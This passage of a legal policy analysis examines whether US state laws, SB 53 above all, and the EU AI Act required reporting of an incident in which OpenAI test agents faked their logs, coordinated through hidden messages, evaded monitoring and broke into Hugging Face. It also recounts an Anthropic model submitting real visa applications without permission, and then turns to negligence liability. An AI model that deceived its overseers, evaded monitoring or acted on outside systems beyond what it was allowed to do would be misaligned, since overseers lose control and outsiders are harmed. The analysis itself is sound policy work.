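Californians could reasonably have expected the law to cover more. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report, and did not mention injury. The July 2025 draft covered a loss of control that damaged property, but late amendments limited the definition to physical harm.

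### Whether the agents' deception was reportable

The fourth definition does not require any harm, so it was the only one that could plausibly have applied. It has three main conditions.

First, the model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The faked logs are the best evidence, because a developer relies on logs to see what its models have done. The hidden messages are weaker evidence, since agents could use them to coordinate without misleading anyone. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test, but they could hardly have kept cheating if OpenAI's monitoring had worked.

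The deception must also have happened "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception would cover a test that gives a model the chance to switch off its monitor, to see whether it does. It is narrower than Mission Local suggests in describing the law as covering events outside an evaluation, which would rule out the break-in. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether agents would falsify records and attack a real company. OpenAI could reply that any hacking test invites a model to get around security controls, but this reads the exception very broadly.

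The last condition is the hardest to meet. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the law sets no baseline for the increase. Hundreds of agents worked together without human direction, hid their actions and attacked an outside company, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that a catastrophic cyberattack by such models had become more likely than anyone had assumed. OpenAI could answer that the agents had a narrow goal, and that breaking into one technology company does not show that they could kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property.

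On the known facts, the fourth definition could be read either way. That ambiguity favours the developer, which is the first to decide whether an event qualifies and may be the only party that knows about it.

### The state's conclusion

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

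That is true, but a model faking its own logs is not an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and neither statement explains why the fourth definition did not apply. Snow also commented roughly two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. OpenAI may have told the state more in private, but there was much less public evidence about deception on 10 August than there was by the end of the month.

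The office's view is not a court ruling, so the Attorney General could still seek a penalty for failing to report. His November lawsuit against OpenAI, however, relies on other state laws. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". According to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout had clearly met the definition by the end of November.

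### Models in training or used only inside the company

SB 53 applies to models that are still under test, as these were, so the break-in fell outside the law for another reason. The incident rules cover any frontier model, whether or not the developer has released it, and an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers a model's development and storage.

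SB 53's other disclosure duties would probably have revealed little. OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report on the two models while it was only testing them. It must send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, but the law does not define "internal use", so a company could argue that testing a model counts as developing it rather than using it. Even if the duty covers tests, a summary might arrive up to three months later and would not have to describe a particular escape.

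SB 53 has a gap for models early in training. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the model deceives its monitors 60% of the way through, after 9 × 10^25 operations. The company is already a frontier developer because it intends to pass the threshold, but the model arguably isn't a frontier model yet. The law only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

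### The same facts in New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force in July 2026, but they probably would not have covered the break-in either. Fischer and Presta report that both use essentially California's definition of an incident, and their 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that meet it.

The deception question would be just as uncertain in those states, but their officials do not have to follow California's interpretation. New York's new AI office could use its rule-making power to explain what evidence shows an increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI also could not have waited for a full investigation there if early evidence already supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

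Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in under the EU's AI Act is disputed, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results. Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face attack arguably fell outside the definition, since it did not cause death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report this incident but that future ones may fall outside the Act. A definition based on results could cover one break-in but not an almost identical one in which the agents happened to do less damage.

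The Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, which adds a second doubt about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, so nobody has had to settle the question. But the EU rules do not require an independent investigation after a report, or require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

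### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as behaviour that "could bypass" another organization's security and expose its confidential data.

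This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in and, because it includes the word "could", probably some failed attacks too. But it would leave out other behaviour that regulators might want to know about. It might not cover an agent that hijacked a public website without reaching confidential information, and it would not cover one that deceived OpenAI without attacking anyone else. Of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI has admitted, the proposal would cover only those that threatened an outsider's information.

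Another case shows the difference between an intrusion and a loss of control. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. OpenAI's definition would probably exclude this episode, although the model acted on a real government system without anyone's permission.

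Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, pointed out that competitors may not be able to absorb the cost of new safeguards as easily as OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that its own improvements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it would benefit from a law that made its rivals pay for safeguards too. The request could also reassure investors and regulators after an embarrassing failure.

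The suspicion is reasonable but not a good reason to reject the proposal. A rule that forces every leading developer to contain its models may be worth having even if it helps OpenAI. Lawmakers could protect smaller companies by limiting the expensive duties to large developers, as SB 53 already does with frameworks. The narrow definition is a better reason for caution, because it would let OpenAI claim credit for reform while most of its losses of control went unreported.

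### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because of the "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The text of the bill mostly supports him on reporting. Its list of reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the controls on a model. The break-in fits both descriptions, assuming that the two models each cost more than $100 million to train.

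Under SB 1047, OpenAI's main defence would have been that the incident did not "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, much like the dispute over SB 53's fourth definition. But SB 1047 would have been easier to apply to the break-in than SB 53. It did not require deception, it had no exception for evaluations designed to provoke the behaviour, and its damage threshold was $500 million instead of $1 billion.

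It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. Its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to evaluation, so OpenAI could have run the test. The bill would have required developers to have strong cybersecurity and a way to shut a model down before they began training it. A shutdown switch would have helped only if someone had noticed the problem and decided to use it, but OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. Annual audits would have started in January 2026, and one might have found weaknesses in the test environment before the agents did.

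A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have advanced state AI policy by about two years. The estimate is plausible for audits, which California still does not require.

### Executive Order N-9-26 and the auditor registry

SB 53's yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Newsom began changing that definition on 18 September 2026 with Executive Order N-9-26. He told the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend a definition that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and covers the ones that large developers had recently reported. The agency had until 16 November to respond.

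The order takes the right approach, because a definition that misses the year's best-known incidents is clearly too narrow. But a definition written to fit those cases could miss new kinds of incident. GovAI recommends also covering near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, and rules on what data developers must preserve. Those two measures would address the limits OpenAI placed on its investigators.

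GovAI suggests testing legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. Without them, a developer may hesitate to describe a near miss that could later be used against it, especially now that California is suing OpenAI. The protections would need limits, or a company could avoid a penalty for reckless testing just by reporting it first.

The state published the agency's recommendations on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting and verified plans for containing and shutting down dangerous models. The expert advisers were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the Governor of California, dozens of incidents came to light while they were working on the report.

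Newsom's order also sped up SB 813 and AB 1405, the laws on independent assessors and auditors that he had signed earlier that month. Under AB 1405, which Bauer-Kahan wrote, registered auditors will assess whether AI systems comply with California law. The order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 December 2027 to set up the auditor registry and begin operating it.

AB 1405 could help California find auditors it can trust, but SB 53 still does not require developers to hire one. An audit for legal compliance also might not have exposed the break-in. An auditor who accepted the state's reading of the law would have had to conclude that OpenAI had no incident to report.

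At the start of December, with Xavier Becerra due to succeed him, Newsom said he planned another executive order. It would let state agencies prepare to carry out new AI safety rules before the legislature passes them (Wolffe, 2026, *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). That could shorten the delay after a new law passes, but only the legislature can change the definition in SB 53.

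## Published frameworks as evidence in negligence lawsuits

SB 53's definitions determine which incidents a developer must report to California, but not whether someone injured by a model can sue. A victim could bring a negligence claim even if the developer had nothing to report, and could use the developer's safety framework to show which dangers the company knew about and which precautions it thought necessary. Lawyers have to argue from older cases about tugboats, streetcars and swimming pools, because no court appears to have decided how much weight such a framework deserves.

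### What a victim has to prove

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), this liability gives injured people some recourse, and the risk of being held liable makes people act reasonably.

A claimant in a negligence case has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. For example, a driver looks at a phone, runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. The driver owed other road users a duty of care and breached it by not watching the road. The breach caused the collision, and the broken leg is the damage. If the driver had run the light without causing any damage, there would be no negligence claim.

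Duty is harder to establish when a criminal uses a company's product to hurt a stranger. California courts generally don't require people to protect others from criminals, but they make an exception when the defendant's own conduct created the risk. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to win it forced a driver off the road and killed him, and the state's supreme court held the station liable. An AI developer whose model helps an attacker is in a similar position if the help was foreseeable. The developer could reply that a general-purpose model is more like a telephone, which criminals also use.

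A published framework helps the victim of a cyberattack, because a company that lists cyberattacks among the severe risks of its models can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen one. If the model acts on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, the developer also can't blame a criminal.

The kind of damage matters too. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court denied compensation to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents away, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. The same reasoning might bar a claim by a hospital that lost only revenue in a cyberattack, but it would not bar a claim by a patient who was physically injured.

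### When leaving out a precaution is careless

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank after its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand wrote that whether the owner should have kept someone aboard depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L.

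When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, P is the drop in probability. Suppose a $400,000 safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 billion loss from three in a thousand to two in a thousand. That reduction of one in a thousand is worth $1 million, which is more than the safeguard costs, so leaving it out is careless.

The answer depends heavily on the estimates. If the safeguard also delayed a release by a week and cost the developer $3 million in profit, the burden would be $3.4 million and leaving it out would look reasonable. If the safeguard cut the risk by one in a hundred instead, it would be worth $10 million and the developer would again be careless. Nobody has good enough accident statistics to choose between these figures, and courts usually ask juries a simpler question, which is what a reasonably careful person would have done.

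The company's own risk assessments may therefore be the best evidence of the probability of harm. If an internal report estimated that probability at one in a hundred, the company's lawyers would struggle to convince a jury that it was one in a thousand.

SB 53's finding that "due care" should be "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" follows the same logic as Hand's test, under which a larger possible loss justifies a more expensive precaution. The finding isn't enforceable, but a judge deciding whether developers owe strangers a duty under ordinary negligence law could cite it as evidence that the California Legislature expected developers to be careful.

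### Five ways to use a framework in court

#### Industry custom

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most tugs didn't carry reliable receivers at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful equipment.

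Industry custom is good evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. A victim can argue that a developer was careless because it skipped a test that its rivals run. Even if no developer runs the test, the victim can argue that they all should.

SB 53 makes industry custom easier to prove. The legislature found that frameworks were already an "industry best practice", and each large developer must publish one, so a lawyer can compare them without a subpoena. But a custom of publishing frameworks doesn't establish a custom of running a particular test. If only two of seven developers promise the test, the victim has shown that it is feasible but not that it is customary.

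#### The company's own rules

Courts disagree about whether a company's breach of its own safety rules is evidence of negligence. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), California's supreme court allowed a jury to consider an employer's safety rules as evidence of what due care required, though not as proof. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

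Minnesota's supreme court went further in *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), a streetcar case. It excluded the company's rules altogether because a company can't set its own legal duty to others by adopting private rules. The court also worried about penalizing companies that set themselves high standards.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own published framework, so the framework isn't an entirely private rule. That gives judges in states that are stricter about admitting private rules a reason to allow the framework as evidence, although the developer could still argue that it promised more than reasonable care requires.

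#### A voluntary undertaking

Someone who has no duty to help can take one on by starting to help. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard didn't have to operate a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

A victim could argue that a developer similarly undertook to protect the public when it promised to test its models. Under the usual rule, the victim must show that the undertaking increased the danger, that the company had taken over a duty someone else owed the victim, or that the harm resulted from somebody's reliance on the undertaking. Reliance is difficult to show because few hospital patients have read an AI company's framework. The argument would be stronger if the hospital had bought the model and cancelled its own security tests because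 the developer promised to run them.

#### Breach of a statute

Section 669 of California's Evidence Code lets a court presume that a defendant was careless if four conditions hold:

1. the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation;
2. the violation caused the death or injury;
3. the harm came from the kind of event the law was designed to prevent;
4. the victim belonged to the group the law was designed to protect.

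The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

A large developer that breaks its framework violates SB 53, so the first condition looks easy to meet. The third is much harder because SB 53 is about catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. If an attack injures one patient, the developer can say that the legislature did not have this kind of event in mind. It can also cite the statement in the findings that the law's purpose is "to create more transparency", which suggests that lawmakers wanted to inform the public rather than set safety standards. The victim could answer that the legislature also wrote of the "protection of the public", and that it would hardly have punished broken safety promises if it had cared only about information.

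Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalty, but that rule doesn't defeat this argument, because a victim using section 669 is seeking compensation through an ordinary negligence claim. The savings clause supports the victim, because it makes SB 53's duties "cumulative with any other duties" and preserves existing rights and remedies. But section 669 only helps to prove carelessness, so the victim must still establish a duty under ordinary law.

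#### Misleading statements

If a developer falsely announced that it had completed every promised test, a customer who bought the model because of that statement could sue for misrepresentation. Someone harmed by the model who never saw the statement might also have a claim under *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). In that case, several school districts had warmly recommended a former employee without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct, and he allegedly assaulted a student at the school that hired him. California's supreme court let the student sue the districts, although only her school had relied on their letters.

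The case applies to misleading statements that create a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury, so it wouldn't help someone who lost only money. The victim would also have to show that somebody relied on the statement and that this reliance led to the injury.

California's Unfair Competition Law also lets people who have lost money or property sue over unlawful or misleading business practices. A court can order the company to return what it took from them and to stop the practice, but it cannot award damages. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's supreme court allowed such a suit over violations of a federal banking law that private people could not enforce directly. A customer could try the same approach with SB 53. The company would argue that the legislature left enforcement to the Attorney General, but the text reserves only the civil penalty for that office.

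### A skipped test and an injured patient

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that, before each release, specialists will spend a week trying to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks. The test costs $400,000. The developer skips it to meet a launch date, although its four main rivals all run it. Criminals then trick the model into helping them shut down a hospital's computers. The shutdown delays a patient's treatment, and she suffers permanent brain damage.

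She sues for $12 million in medical costs and lost earnings and $8 million for pain and suffering. Her lawyer shows the jury the framework, which proves that the company foresaw this kind of attack and considered the test necessary. The rivals' frameworks and test records show that the test was practical and customary. The lawyer also asks the judge to presume negligence under section 669, because the company violated SB 53 by breaking its promise.

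The developer argues that the test was a precaution beyond what the law required, and that the delay would have cost far more than $400,000. It adds that the criminals caused the injury and that the hospital should have had backup systems.

The patient has the better case on breach. The developer's promise to run the test might, on its own, reflect unusual ambition, but it's difficult to call the test excessive when every major competitor runs it. Skipping it to meet a launch date would also look bad to a jury.

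The plaintiff could still lose on causation. She has to convince the jury that the test would probably have exposed the weakness, that the developer would have fixed it, and that the fix would have stopped these criminals. The developer will say that the criminals could have used another model. In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), a delivery worker sued after unknown men assaulted her at an apartment complex with poor security. She lost because she couldn't show that better security would have kept her attackers out.

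An older case, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), helps the patient. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. California's supreme court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would have been a witness. The patient could argue that the developer deprived her of her best evidence by skipping the test. But courts have rarely extended *Haft*, and she could partly replace that evidence by having an expert run the test on the same model now. If the expert broke the model's safeguards in two days, a jury might well conclude that the developer's specialists would have done so in a week.

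If she won, the jury would divide the fault. Suppose it assigned 25% to the developer and the rest to the criminals, whom nobody can find. In California, each defendant is responsible for all of the economic loss but only for its own share of pain and suffering. The developer would owe the full $12 million in economic loss plus a quarter of the $8 million for pain and suffering, or $14 million in total, which is 14 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

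### Following a weak framework is not a full defence

Now suppose the developer's framework never mentioned the test. The developer kept every promise it had made, its rivals still ran the test, and the same patient was injured. The developer tells the jury that it obeyed SB 53.

Following its own framework should help a developer only a little. Courts generally treat obeying a statute as evidence of care but not proof, and SB 53's savings clause says that its duties don't "relieve any party" from duties under other law. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a company also can't define reasonable care for itself. If a developer could avoid liability by following its own framework, its safest legal strategy would be to write one that promised almost nothing.

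The best precedent for the developer is *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993). A child became severely ill after taking aspirin that had warnings only in English, which his Spanish-speaking mother couldn't read. California's supreme court ruled for the manufacturer because lawmakers and regulators had considered the language of drug labels and required only English. But the California legislature left AI developers to decide which tests to run, so there is no public decision on testing for a court to defer to.

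A detailed framework could still help a careful developer. If the company had run ten demanding tests, hired outsiders to check the results and recorded its reasons for leaving out an eleventh, a jury might decide that it had acted reasonably even though harm occurred. Under SB 1047, the quality of a developer's protocol would similarly have been relevant to whether it took reasonable care, but not conclusive.

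### Why lawsuits may not make developers careful enough

One objection to using frameworks in court is that it would make companies write weaker ones. The Minnesota court had this worry in 1898, and AI developers have been removing promises from their frameworks even without such lawsuits. After a company's framework is read aloud at trial, the company's lawyer will probably advise shortening it.

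But negligence law also makes a thin framework risky. The company has less evidence that it was careful, and it looks worse next to rivals with more detailed frameworks. Deleting a promise also protects a company less in a negligence case than under SB 53. The state can't penalize a company for breaking a promise that is no longer in its framework, but a victim can show the jury the old version as evidence that the company knew about the precaution and once thought it necessary. The victim might also use the deletion itself as evidence, because SB 53 requires the company to publish a justification for any material change to its framework.

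California's Evidence Code also protects companies that improve their safety after an accident. A victim generally can't use a later precaution to prove that the company had been negligent, so a developer can strengthen its framework after an incident without giving the victim an easy argument. These protections would be less effective if all the leading companies weakened their frameworks together, because a victim could no longer point to a stronger custom.

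The most serious problem is that a catastrophe could cost more than any developer can pay. Suppose a company has $20 billion in assets and a precaution would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. The precaution is worth $100 million to the public. But the company can't lose more than its $20 billion, so owners who thought only about damages would spend at most $2 million on it.

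Insurance could narrow this gap if insurers charged careless developers more, but insurers may not be able to cover the largest losses. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an amended registration statement in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to insure against the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where a developer also ran a risk too large to insure. Developers would then pay for some of that risk before a catastrophe, but judges would have to estimate the size of a disaster that had not happened.

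Negligence suits are therefore most useful when the harm is large enough to justify a lawsuit and small enough for the company to pay for, as in the injured patient's case. An engineered pandemic would cause more harm than the company could pay for, so protecting people from one would require rules that apply before the model is released.

### What an audit is worth in court under SB 813

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up state-designated auditors called independent verification organizations. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, originally wanted to give audited companies much stronger protection from lawsuits. Under the March 2025 version, a private body would have certified AI models, and certification would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. Under another version, which BillTrack50 summarizes, courts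 would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee criticized the complete defence because immunity removes a company's reason to be careful and forces victims to bear losses that others caused. The bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, also hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually disagree about lawsuits, opposed that version.

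Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". No company has to hire an auditor, and failing to meet one of the standards doesn't create liability by itself.

In the patient's case, the developer could show the jury that an auditor had examined its safeguards before the release. Her lawyer could ask what the auditor had tested, what the report concluded, and whether the developer had acted on it. Under the law, the fact that an audit took place is relevant whatever its result. A company that ignored a critical report might therefore be worse off in court than one that never commissioned an audit, and that risk could discourage companies from commissioning them.

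The auditors' independence will also affect how much a jury trusts them. The companies they assess can pay them reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The state must consider whether auditors are free from the companies' control and can suspend those with conflicts of interest.

It is less clear which standards count. A June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a commission to publish two kinds of standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). One kind would have covered compliance with state law, and the other whether a model's risk was appropriate to its uses and potential harm. The second kind would have given juries an outside benchmark for safety. The enacted law has no commission and mostly tells the Government Operations Agency how to choose auditors, while working groups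 help identify standards.

The statute gives the agency until January 2028 to develop its criteria. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) gives a deadline of 1 May 2027, after Newsom ordered the state to move faster. Until the agency acts, a developer can commission a private audit and offer it as ordinary evidence, but can't claim for it the status that SB 813 gives to audits under a recognized standard.

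### Lawsuits against AI developers so far

The main public lawsuits rely more on what companies have said about AI's dangers and their own safety than on specific promises in their frameworks. Several also include claims under laws that differ from negligence in what the plaintiff must prove and what a court can award.

The clearest use of a framework is in a Hawaii suit against OpenAI. The plaintiff, who describes the suit in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, asks for a pause in the state until the company carries out safety measures it has itself called necessary. These include its published safety framework and an earlier commitment to spend 20% of its resources on safety research. The suit includes a public nuisance claim, which concerns interference with rights that the whole community shares. A court would first have to decide that OpenAI had broken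 a promise, and a pause would be a drastic remedy for that.

California's suit of 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in comes closest to testing safety promises after a real incident. In the opening paragraphs of its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of breaking internal policies but doesn't name the Preparedness Framework among them. The office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. The state isn't suing for negligence, but a victim who did would make the same arguments about breach and foreseeability.

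The state can win civil penalties without showing that the attack injured anyone. It is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That is small next to SB 53's $1 million maximum, but courts can count many more violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. If a judge counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, OpenAI could owe far more than it would under SB 53.

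Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits brought a much broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The practices the nonprofits call unlawful include developing self-improving AI and superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

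The nonprofits open their complaint with the Hugging Face break-in and other attacks by AI agents, then cite the companies' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future will go very badly. They argue that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm. Executives' warnings are good evidence that a company foresaw a danger, but weaker evidence that it failed to take a particular precaution. The companies could naturally reply that their frameworks are the plan. If they do, the nonprofits can demand records showing whether the companies followed those frameworks.

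The nonprofits first have to show that they lost money or property. California's supreme court made this easier in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), which allowed an organization to sue if it had spent resources responding to a business practice that threatened its mission. Even so, a judge is much more likely to order one company to monitor its tests than to halt an entire industry's work.

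Other states have focused on ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 on claims including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General accuses the company of pursuing growth despite knowing that the chatbot was dangerous, including to children.

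Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. A framework about biological weapons and large cyberattacks has little to do with whether a chatbot encouraged a teenager's delusions, so even a victory for the states might not establish how courts should treat such a framework.

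California lawmakers have been more willing to let victims sue when chatbots harm children. SB 1119, a September 2026 law, regulates companion chatbots that talk to minors and lets an injured child, or a parent acting for the child, sue over violations. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the session's other AI and privacy bills left enforcement to state agencies or the Attorney General. A child hurt by a chatbot can therefore sue under SB 1119, while someone hurt in an AI-assisted cyberattack still has to prove negligence.
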